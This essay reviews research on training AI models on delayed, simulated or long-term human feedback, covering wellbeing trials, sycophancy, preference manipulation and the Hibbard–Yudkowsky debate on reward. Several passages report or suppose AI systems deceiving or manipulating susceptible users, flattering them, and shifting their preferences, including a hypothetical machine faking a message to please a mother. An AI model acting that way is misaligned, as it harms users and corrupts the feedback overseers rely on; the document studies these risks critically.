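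The simulator and the assistant may share errors because they may be language models trained on much the same text. If both wrongly treat late-night conversation as a harmless way to relax, the simulated woman will wake up refreshed, and her later rating will confirm the assistant's mistake. Training on preferences can also make an accurate simulator less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines a model that predicts the risk of a hazard. At first, the model's estimates in unfamiliar layouts were accurate to within 2.4 percentage points. After training on a judge's comparisons, it overstated the risk in some conditions. Decisions that still used the old risk threshold yielded 3.2 percentage points less utility than decisions based on a model whose training took account of how the judge made comparisons.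 Choosing a new threshold recovered the loss but required knowing the true risks. Most chat models have had some preference training, so a company that uses one as a simulator has reason to check its probabilities.

Simulated people can also err by being too sensible. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students who held a particular misconception. After receiving feedback, they tended to abandon the misconception and solve the problem afresh, almost regardless of whether the feedback addressed their misconception or a different one. Models that were better at solving problems were worse at staying in character. A simulated tired woman might likewise think clearly about her sleep and go to bed, which would make the warm reply look harmless.

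Comparing simulated people with real ones can reduce such errors. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that starts with a written description of a user and a record of a real conversation. Several simulators, each built on a different model, play the user from the description. A judge notes where the simulated behaviour differs from the real one, and another model revises the description. Using different models helps expose errors specific to one model, but not errors they all share.

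**Long chains of causes.** A short simulation gives errors less time to compound but leaves out whatever happens later. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees N steps of the future, the part she doesn't see can change the difference in value between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at any step. The bound shrinks exponentially as N grows, which sounds reassuring, but the speed depends on the discount factor. Let each day's reward lie between −1 and 1, and let the evaluator see 60 days. With γ = 0.9 a day the bound is 0.03, so almost nothing that matters is missing. With γ = 0.99 it is 108, more than half of the largest difference that is possible at all. Getting it down to 1 would take nearly a year and a half of simulated life. The proof also assumes that the evaluator sees what really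 happens, so it says nothing about the errors a simulator would make over that time.

The formula for hindsight value holds the person's preferences θ fixed, but a real person who gives her rating afterwards uses whatever preferences she has by then. Hindsight feedback therefore removes the reward for misleading people about the outcome, but still rewards changing their preferences so that they rate it higher. Hibbard's 2001 design had this second flaw.

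### Waiting for what really happens

An earlier workshop version of *RLHS* put more weight on simply delaying human feedback. Unlike simulated outcomes, real ones can't share the assistant's errors, and they reflect causes that nobody thought to simulate. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026) built a browser extension called BITE to find out what collecting later judgements involves.

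BITE detects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics on which people often act, such as shopping, travel, homework and relationships. After such a conversation, it asks the user to rate the reply from 1 to 5 on qualities including accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness. It then searches the user's Gmail for an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking after a request for travel advice. When it finds one, it shows the user the original exchange and asks whether it influenced her and whether she would now rate it differently.

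Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Of these conversations, 71 received both an early and a later rating, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell in 32 of the 71 pairs and rose in 8, with an average change of −0.38. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 pairs and rose in 3. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

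The pattern is consistent with early ratings being optimistic forecasts, but the evidence is weak. Of the five qualities tested, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), and that change would not be significant after correcting for five tests. Asking people whether they would now rate a reply differently may also prompt them to find fault. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that the outcome was obvious. Later ratings also rely on memory, which is biased towards endings.

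The emails are only a rough sign that something has happened. The extension's topic classifier was right 77% of the time on a public dataset of everyday conversations. An email that shares many words with a conversation may not have resulted from it. The extension also missed conversations on phones.

A large company could easily afford to collect such ratings. Participants received between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $4.50 to $11.30 per pair of ratings, and the payment also covered a daily diary. At that rate, 11,000 pairs, as many as the comparisons Liang and colleagues simulated for each assistant, would cost between $50,000 and $124,000 in payments and take about 1,240 people two weeks. However, the company could not shorten the wait for outcomes, and it would have to collect new ratings as the assistant changed.

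Privacy is a harder limit, because BITE has to read conversations and emails and record the sites a person visits to connect advice with its results. It stores the browsing record on the user's computer and asks for permission to share it only when a follow-up occurs, and only for the period between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. People who agree to install such a tool probably care less about privacy than most. BITE also reads emails from people who never agreed to take part.

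The two approaches work better together. A company could follow up a random sample of real conversations, simulate their outcomes as well, and check how often the simulated person's later judgement matches the real person's. Where they agree, it could rely on simulation for the thousands of comparisons that training needs. The sample would have to be random, because a system that relies on emails to learn outcomes will mostly cover bookings and purchases. The woman who stayed up until two, for example, gets no email confirming that she slept badly, so somebody would have to ask her the next morning.

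## Checking whether people are better off or have only been changed

Asking the woman the next morning how she slept would supply one missing outcome. To find out whether the assistant makes people's lives better, researchers need a randomised trial, because people who choose to spend their evenings with a chatbot probably differ from those who don't. They have to follow up weeks later, when the pleasure of the conversation has worn off. They also have to measure outcomes such as mood, sleep or time with friends, not only how much people like the assistant.

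Comparing people who talk to a flattering assistant with people who talk to a neutral one measures the effect of flattery, but both groups could still be worse off than people who used no assistant. The main trials so far have followed people for one week to about a month, so effects over years are still unknown.

### Advice that people follow without benefit

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies or interests. Everyone answered questions about mood, anxiety, depression and satisfaction before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into a single wellbeing score.

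At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The rate stayed above 60% even for the most severe problems and for high-stakes advice. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly.

Following the advice did not make people better off than the control group, who had discussed hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on wellbeing than the control group. Two to three weeks later they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so a small benefit or a small harm is possible. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the follow-up score by 0.05 compared with withholding them, but only to the level of the control group.

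Without the control group, the greater improvement among people who followed advice could have been mistaken for a benefit of the advice. At the follow-up, people who followed advice about their problems had improved by 0.11 more than those who ignored it, but the same gap in the hobby group was 0.17. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both act on advice and feel better. Or people may say that they followed the advice and feel better because they think the researchers hope to hear it.

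The trial tested one short conversation, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the result doesn't settle whether talking to one is better than not talking to one.

### Loneliness after a session and after a month

The evidence on loneliness is conflicting. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In one of their studies, the benefit continued over a week of daily use.

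Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, though they tended to reduce dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and spent less time with other people.

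That last finding doesn't establish that a month of chatbot use makes people lonelier. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

Both sets of results could be true. If a man's loneliness falls by 5 points during every session and rises by 5 again by the next evening, measurements before and after each session would show a reliable benefit, but a comparison of the first and last days of the month would show none. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues' (2025) randomised trial of sustained use also found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social health.

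The effect may also depend on who is using the companion. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the long-term effects of chatbots. It suggests that companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network, but that people who hand over their emotional coping to one for a long time risk becoming dependent. The average effect across both groups could be close to zero even if companions help one and harm the other.

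### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery on 1,364 people in the United States over three weeks. They assigned each person to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about things they were doing or considering. The researchers chose topics where simple agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

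By the end, people with the flattering assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did. They felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The researchers found no difference between the groups in emotional wellbeing or in how well people felt others understood them.

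Ibrahim and colleagues think that the assistant's effortless understanding raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In an earlier study of 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering version expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them. The explanation is plausible, but the difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. The reported comparison is with the neutral assistant, and the group without an assistant answered only the first and last surveys, so it is unclear whether people with the flattering assistant were less satisfied than they would have been with no assistant.

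Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to make amends after a quarrel when they got approving replies than when they got disapproving ones. In a study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one. One flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the difference in the earlier study may therefore have come from disapproval making people more willing to make amends. But the two teams measured different things, so their results don't flatly contradict each other.

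### Ratings of conversations that may do harm

Participants in trials know they are being studied, and researchers choose the topics. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, instead studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

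Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Where the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened, the share depended on the type of harm. It was below average when users had sent a message the assistant wrote for them and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", but still above average when users had adopted a false belief.

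A method that waits for the outcome before asking for a rating would probably catch the regretted message. It would miss many of the false beliefs, because someone who still believes in a conspiracy sees nothing to regret and may be grateful to the assistant for confirming it.

These observations cover only conversations, so they don't show how users' lives went afterward. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A user who asked for a ready-made message and liked it may not have been harmed.

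### Training that finds the susceptible few

Before this evidence from real users, Williams and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who were susceptible to it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Further safety training and automatic filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

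The following year, flattery, a milder fault, appeared in a real product when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues have since tested a more recent reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those the reward model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This kind of reward model seems safer than raw thumbs-ups, but it doesn't steer the assistant away from such replies.

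An assistant that harms only a few susceptible users is hard to catch in a trial. If 2% of users lose one standard deviation of wellbeing and nobody else is affected, the average falls by 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 40,000 people per group to detect that. Researchers therefore have to count the people who get much worse as well as compare averages. Luettgau and colleagues did this with questionnaires on depression and anxiety, and found that about 6 to 8% of people deteriorated in every group. But the control group had only about 250 people, so the trial could easily have missed an extra 2% among those who received advice.

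### Which self should judge

A harder problem is that people's standards can change. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people spent as much time with others as before but found it less satisfying, apparently because their standards had risen. If an assistant instead taught people to expect less of their friends, their satisfaction could rise without their friendships improving, and a trial would wrongly show a benefit. Hibbard withdrew his original plan in 2012 because a machine could raise people's satisfaction by modifying them.

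Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a mathematical form. In the usual model, a fixed function scores each situation and action. In theirs, the score also depends on the person's present preferences, θ, and the system's actions can change θ. The total for a course of events then depends on whose preferences do the scoring:

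- earlier self: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀)
- later self: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ_T)
- each moment's own self: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

Here θ₀ stands for the preferences at the start and θ_T for those at the end. If θ never changes, all three totals are the same.

Suppose a person prefers to spend her evenings with friends in an earlier state and with an assistant in a later one. The assistant can leave her as she is or gradually move her into the later state. This example uses made-up scores and leaves out the brief period of change.

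| Life | Earlier self's score | Later self's score |
|---|---|---|
| She stays as she is and sees friends | 6 | 3 |
| She changes and talks to the assistant | 4 | 8 |

Her earlier self favours staying as she is, by 6 to 4, while her later self favours the change, by 8 to 3. The change also has the higher combined score, 12 to 9. If both selves have to agree, neither life is chosen, and the assistant presumably does not intervene.

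An ordinary trial compares ratings from people who haven't changed with ratings from people who have. The control group still rates its evenings at 6, while the group with the assistant now rates its evenings at 8. The measured benefit is 2 points, and nobody has run the trial incorrectly or answered dishonestly.

Letting the earlier self decide would rule out some changes that most people would call improvements. Suppose the table describes a man who is afraid of company. At first he scores an evening at home at 6 and an evening with friends at 4. The assistant helps him overcome his fear, and afterwards he scores them at 3 and 8. These four numbers are the same as the woman's, so a rule that uses only the numbers can't protect her from the assistant without also preventing it from helping him.

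Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change. They concluded that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of the eight uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system. A trial's control group gives an estimate of these, at least on average. But the frightened man might become more afraid without the system. Carroll and colleagues also found that planning over a shorter period can partly reduce the incentive to influence people, but this conflicts with the aim of having a system take the distant future into account.

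Researchers could still collect evidence that isn't in the table. Before the trial, they could ask people which changes in themselves they would welcome. The man might say he wishes he were less afraid, and the woman might say she would hate to prefer a chatbot to her friends. Researchers could also record facts that don't depend on anyone's standards, such as hours of sleep and meetings with friends, and they could withdraw the assistant for a month and ask again. None of this is decisive, since people sometimes come to welcome changes they never asked for, but it would distinguish many cases that a satisfaction score alone would not.

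### A mode trained for wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Training for immediate approval would remain the norm for tasks such as coding and summarising. In the wellbeing mode, users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks a problem through with them, or a coach who challenges them.

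Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether another person's ambiguous messages are a sign of romantic interest. Each time, the assistant replies that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is wrong, but over several weeks the reassurance can delay an honest look at the situation. They describe three kinds of training signal that might penalise this pattern, in order of cost.

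The easiest method is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing. For instance, a reply might earn credit for helping the user tolerate uncertainty, or for offering comfort without endorsing a doubtful belief. Researchers would first have to check that high-scoring replies lead to better outcomes.

A more expensive option, similar to RUDDER, is to reward changes in a model's prediction of how a conversation will eventually turn out. If Φ(s) is the prediction in state s, the system receives an extra reward at each step of

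γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ = 1 and Φ is 0 at the end, the extra rewards add up to the negative of the starting prediction, whatever the system did. This means they don't change which policy is best, and also that they can't fix a badly chosen goal, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge.

The signal that takes the most work to collect comes from comparing whole courses of conversation and preferring those that end with less regret or greater clarity, because someone has to follow users over time. Anderson and colleagues suggest optional surveys days or weeks later, including established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Companies would use the answers to evaluate the mode, and would train on them only after validating them.

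Low regret is a risky target because people often feel no regret after an assistant misleads them. The proposal would set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, separate from the wellbeing score. This is sensible, but it requires a way to detect manipulation without relying on the user to notice it.

Some critics would say that long-term wellbeing is too hard to measure and that trying would invite surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention without checking how this affects people's lives in the long run. Their own measurements would be optional and collect as little data as possible. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the present arrangement is neutral, but it doesn't show that follow-up surveys are accurate enough to train on. Other critics would rather change the interface and leave the training alone.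 Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval would continue to counteract the interface changes.

A voluntary mode also helps only those who choose it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging assistants for three turns each, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, and were no more likely than the other participants to find its advice the most useful. If a company offers a coach, the people who most need it may therefore stay with the flattering assistant. But these people were choosing in the middle of a conversation about a personal problem, and might choose differently if asked at a calmer time what sort of help they want for the coming month.

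### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding people's wishes for their own good. An assistant trained for wellbeing could be accused of it because someone at a company has to define wellbeing, and the assistant may resist what a user asks for. Anderson and colleagues answer that the user chooses the mode, receives a short reason for any disagreement, and can overrule the assistant or switch the mode off. They want the reasons to refer to evidence and the user's stated goals. They acknowledge that defaults, labels and interface design can still push people towards a choice, and say auditors should check these too.

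Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, use "alignment myopia" to describe training AI systems on immediate preferences without enough attention to later consequences. They cite recommender systems as a warning, because the move from clicks to long-term retention did not solve problems such as addiction. They add that evidence of long-term effects usually arrives after the company has built the model.

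They answer the charge of paternalism by refusing to define welfare in a single way. They point out that standards of wellbeing differ between cultures, and that something good for one person may be bad for others. Designers should therefore keep these systems immediately useful and state openly whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period, by which values, and who gains or loses. People could then object to a company's choice, which is hard to do when it is hidden in a reward model. Openness doesn't determine which choice is right, and a user who disagrees with every definition offered still has to pick one.

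The right to overrule the assistant also has a drawback. Suppose the woman switches on the coach at noon and asks it to help her get to bed by eleven. At midnight she tells it to stop nagging and keep talking. If it obeys at once, she has undone the plan while tired, and the mode has given her little more than a reminder. If it refuses until morning, it serves the goal she chose at noon by denying her what she wants now. Anderson and colleagues would let her overrule it. As a compromise, she could decide at noon how hard overruling it should be, for example by having the assistant wait ten minutes before it resumes the conversation. She would then have chosen the restriction herself, although she might still resent it at midnight.

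## Does the approach rest on a behaviourist picture of people?

The woman who sets herself a rule at noon and resents it at midnight is not much like one of Skinner's rats, because she makes plans and has opinions about her own wishes. In December 2002, Yudkowsky told Hibbard on the SL4 mailing list that Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness drew on a discredited psychology that underestimated people. Their dispute mixed claims about people with claims about machines, and some of these claims hold up much better than others.

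### The exchange of December 2002

Hibbard began by contrasting the machine's motives with ours. "Human values are mostly self-interest," he wrote. He allowed that people, as social animals, also have some altruistic values, but thought that these mostly depend on social pressure. He argued that power corrupts because very powerful people can escape this pressure and go back to being selfish.

Yudkowsky replied that this was the "Standard Social Sciences Model", a label for the view that people are born with few motives and learn the rest from their surroundings. He recommended Steven Pinker's book *The Blank Slate* and said that human altruism has far more innate structure than the behaviourists believed.

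Hibbard answered that he had heard Pinker lecture on that book, and that his ideas about selfishness came largely from Pinker's earlier *How the Mind Works*. He suspected that Yudkowsky took him for a follower of Skinner because Yudkowsky was imagining reinforcement learning without a solution to temporal credit assignment. Hibbard argued that a robust solution needs a simulation of the world, and that planning emerges from that simulation.

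Yudkowsky had already assumed such a simulation, and it didn't change his mind. He added that moral complexity doesn't emerge from reinforcement alone, that people may have goals beyond happiness, and that a machine able to modify itself would remove the part that lets reinforcement change its goals.

### Planning and inner states

Hibbard's theory depends on simulation, an inner process of the kind that behaviourism in its fullest form kept out of psychology. In another message, Hibbard sketched how brains might have evolved. They first connected sensors to actions, then learned from results, and then began to simulate events that weren't happening, to trace late rewards to their causes. He compared this with chess, where a beginner may consider as many alternatives as a master, but the master thinks in larger units that come from many earlier plans and their results.

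Research on the brain supports part of this picture. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes two processes by which people value actions. A "model-free" process favours actions that have worked before, and a "model-based" one represents the outcomes an action would lead to. Reinforcement learning in the brain's dopamine system adjusts both. Suppose the woman's first meeting moves from ten o'clock to seven. The model-based process can lead her to go to bed early that same night, while through the model-free one, staying up loses its appeal only after several miserable mornings.

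Hibbard therefore had a good answer to the charge that he ignored inner states. But a world model only predicts that a late night will lead to a bad morning. It doesn't determine how much the morning matters to her, or whether reward is all she cares about. (The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has since used "behaviourist" for something else, a reward function that depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world.)

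### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist, thinks that adding a world model concedes the argument. In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, he accepts that reinforcement may tune small circuits in a mind, but he objects to "global" reinforcement learning, in which one reward signal controls everything the system does.

Loosemore's example is a student who spends years in poverty at college and later gets a good job. The student can't have learned to go to college by trying it at random and being pleased with the result, since he went only once and the reward came about a decade later. Behaviourists dealt with such cases by adding mechanisms to their theory, such as records of past actions that the mind scans from time to time. Loosemore argues that these mechanisms ended up explaining everything interesting, and that psychologists then saw no point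 in mentioning reinforcement.

The best reply came from Kaj Sotala, who commented on the essay that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook defines reinforcement learning by the problem to be solved, so any method that solves it counts, including one that plans. Hibbard had made the same point in 2006, calling reinforcement learning a "formal problem statement" and giving evolution and the scientific method as examples. Loosemore answered that if the machinery is clever enough to handle real life, it makes no sense for a single number to ultimately control it.

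Sotala is right about the definition, but it is so broad that we learn very little about people by calling them reinforcement learners. Loosemore's forecast has proved largely wrong. He wrote that learning to cook a meal by reinforcement would take all the computing power in "the local galactic cluster", and that the best algorithms could barely match an insect. Engineers now use reinforcement learning to train assistants that hold long conversations about people's marriages. But he was partly right about where the ability comes from, because these assistants first learn language by predicting enormous amounts of text. Another commenter foresaw this combination, suggesting that reinforcement learning is weak alone but could be very strong when combined with powerful unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without rewards.

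Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, offers an alternative he calls swarm relaxation. A mind of this kind has a great many small parts, and each adjusts to satisfy weak constraints that link it to the others. Its motives come from the same process, so no single goal can override everything else. Suppose the midnight assistant has a constraint of strength 2 to be warm, one of 1.5 to protect the user's sleep and one of 1 to respect the plan she made at noon. An invitation to stay satisfies only the first, for a total of 2, and a curt goodnight satisfies the other two, for 2.5. A kind goodnight satisfies all three, for 4.5, so the parts would tend to settle on it.

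This is an attractive account of how people weigh things up, but it differs less from maximising a quantity than Loosemore suggests. In the simplest networks of this type, where any two parts influence each other equally, every adjustment raises a total score or leaves it unchanged, even though the network never calculates that score. If the constraint about sleep actually responds to an idle phone, the assistant can still satisfy it without anyone sleeping more.

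Loosemore also argues that people are swarm relaxation intelligences, so about seven billion of them already exist, while nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind he criticises. This is evidence that swarm relaxation intelligences can work, but people aren't reliably safe when they have a lot of power, as Hibbard had pointed out.

### Are people mostly selfish?

Yudkowsky's account of altruism almost reverses Hibbard's, which held that a person freed from social pressure would become more selfish. Yudkowsky argued that our ancestors lived in groups where they debated one another's motives and were imperfect at deceiving each other. He thought such creatures evolve sincere altruistic motives, together with a talent for rationalising selfish acts. Someone who became clever or well-informed enough to see through the rationalisations would therefore become less selfish and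 be a genuine altruist.

Both could be right about different people. In a common experiment, one person receives some money and may share it with an anonymous stranger. Many people give some away, but when Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues arranged in 1994 that even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what, nearly two-thirds gave nothing. Social pressure matters a great deal, then, although over a third still gave something. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2006 that most 18-month-old children would help an adult they didn't know reach a dropped object, for no reward. Children that age have had a lot of experience with adults, so this doesn't prove that helping is innate, but social pressure alone doesn't easily explain it.

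Hibbard's design doesn't need people to be selfish. He brought up human selfishness to explain why the machine should have different motives, and a machine rewarded for human happiness would have the same reward if people were entirely unselfish. Innate altruism doesn't count against reinforcement learning either. Hibbard quoted the researcher Eric Baum, who described people as reinforcement learners whose innate reward system includes a desire for parental approval and an urge to stop one's child from crying. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* likewise counts "various social drives" as part of the human reward function. Yudkowsky's point about innate structure therefore defeats a blank-slate theory, but not the theory that people learn by reinforcement from innate rewards.

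An account that can add a new reward to explain every kind act no longer rules out much behaviour. It also does not easily explain what Sen called commitment, doing right at one's own expense.

Yudkowsky's stronger point was that the machine doesn't share our evolutionary past, so reinforcement wouldn't recreate our moral complexity and its designers would have to transfer it directly. Hibbard replied that human ethics grows out of emotions and social life, and that a machine could develop its own ethics by living among people whose happiness it valued. In *SIAI critique*, his collected criticisms of Yudkowsky's institute, he stated this as the principle that values can only be derived from values.

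The two men disagreed less than it sounded, since both thought the machine's values had to come from somewhere. They disagreed about whether happiness carries enough information. If two people are equally happy, one because she forgave her brother and the other because she got even with hers, a machine rewarded for happiness gets the same reward for both. Its world model may represent the difference in detail, but forgiveness earns a higher reward only if it leads to more happiness later.

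### Goals beyond happiness

When Yudkowsky asked about people with goals beyond happiness, Hibbard answered that achieving goals makes people happy. It often does, but a mother who wants her son to be safe will be as relieved by a false message that he is safe as by a true one, as long as she never finds out. If rescuing him takes the machine 5 units of effort and faking the message takes 1, a machine that values only her happiness will send the fake message. Counting her long-term happiness doesn't change this if the machine can keep up the deception.

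One of Hibbard's own examples supports the same conclusion. To show that a machine would protect its values, he suggested asking any sane mother whether she would alter her brain so that she no longer loved her children. She would surely refuse, and probably even if her children made her miserable and the operation promised contentment, so she cares about something besides her own future happiness.

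Another reason to doubt Hibbard's answer is that wanting something and enjoying it involve partly different brain processes. Muehlhauser and Helm report a view that pleasure is a "gloss" that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to a sensation. Desire depends on the dopamine system. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food but still make the facial movements that go with enjoying sugar. The reverse can also happen. The woman may feel a strong pull to open the assistant at midnight but get little pleasure from it, and a record of her visits would mainly reflect how much she wanted to use it.

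Yudkowsky tentatively held that good consists of people getting what they want, however they define it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a similar approach, based on preferences, dominates current research, whether researchers adopt it openly or assume it under the name of "reward" or "utility". The paper traces this approach to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. RLHF's model of people therefore comes more from economics than from Skinner's behaviourism. It assumes that people choose rationally but with some random error, which can misdescribe them just as badly as a theory of conditioned habits.

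Asking people about their inner states is only a partial remedy. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed, and the rest gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. Behaviourists had some reason to distrust introspection, even if they were wrong to leave out the mind.

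### When rewards reduce interest

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan call motivation intrinsic when someone does something for its own sake, such as playing the piano for pleasure. Rewards can weaken this kind of motivation. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which the children already liked doing. A week or two later, with no certificate on offer, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received nothing.

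A simple reinforcement learner wouldn't end up drawing less than it did before the rewards began. Suppose drawing is worth 1 to a child and a certificate adds another 1. While certificates keep coming, the child's estimate of what drawing is worth rises from 1 towards 2. When they stop, the prediction errors turn negative and the estimate falls back towards 1, but not below it. To explain why the children drew less than before, a theory needs a further assumption, such as that children conclude drawing must be a chore if adults reward it. Deci and Ryan's own explanation is that people need to feel they act from choice, and that a reward can make them feel controlled.

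Psychologists have argued for decades about how common the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards don't generally harm intrinsic motivation. They found a negative effect only when people expected a tangible reward just for doing a task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. Expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what people had to do to earn them, while praise increased it by 0.33. In 2001 Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce answered that rewards can increase interest in dull tasks, and that rewards needn't reduce interest when they depend on how well people do.

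The two sides disagree about how far the effect extends, but both find it when people expect a prize simply for doing something they already enjoy. This is fairly common in apps that hand out points and badges.

This matters if a machine starts rewarding people, though it is not an objection to rewarding a machine. An assistant trained to increase the number of evenings on which users play the piano might discover that awarding points works well, but the number would stay high only while the points lasted. Rewards also make it harder for a system to infer what people value. If a woman plays every evening while she is earning points, her playing is weak evidence that she loves music.

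### Human reward as a target

*AI Alignment and Human Reward*, by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, examines whether an AI system should look past people's choices to the reward function in the brain from which their other values develop. Butlin describes a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. It assigns positive value to food and some kinds of social contact, and negative value to injury, but people have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends. Butlin judges any target for alignment by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

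Butlin gives three reasons for doubt. First, in standard reinforcement learning the reward reaches the agent from outside, but an animal has to generate its own reward signal from what it perceives. On a view he takes from Andrew Barto, the learner is a sort of homunculus inside the mind, and stimulating the brain directly could produce a high-reward life. Second, nobody is sure how reward relates to pleasure. If they are the same, a life of pleasant illusions would be very high in reward. Third, people may not have a single reward function. They seem to learn values through several systems, which may use different reward functions, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice.

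The third doubt is the most basic, because a machine can't aim at something that doesn't exist. Muehlhauser and Helm are more hopeful. They suggest, as a possibility for neuroscientists to investigate, that the model-based system may contain a fairly consistent set of values, which habits and other crude processes obscure in people's behaviour.

Butlin also sees grounds for optimism. A high-reward life would include plenty of food and little physical suffering, and it would include good relationships if social rewards require real friends. It would also involve learning and developing one's abilities if, as some researchers think, progress in learning is itself rewarding, which would partly explain intrinsic motivation.

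This argument depends heavily on the condition about real friends. If the brain's social rewards respond to feeling understood, a flattering assistant like the one Ibrahim and colleagues tested could trigger them without giving the person a real friend.

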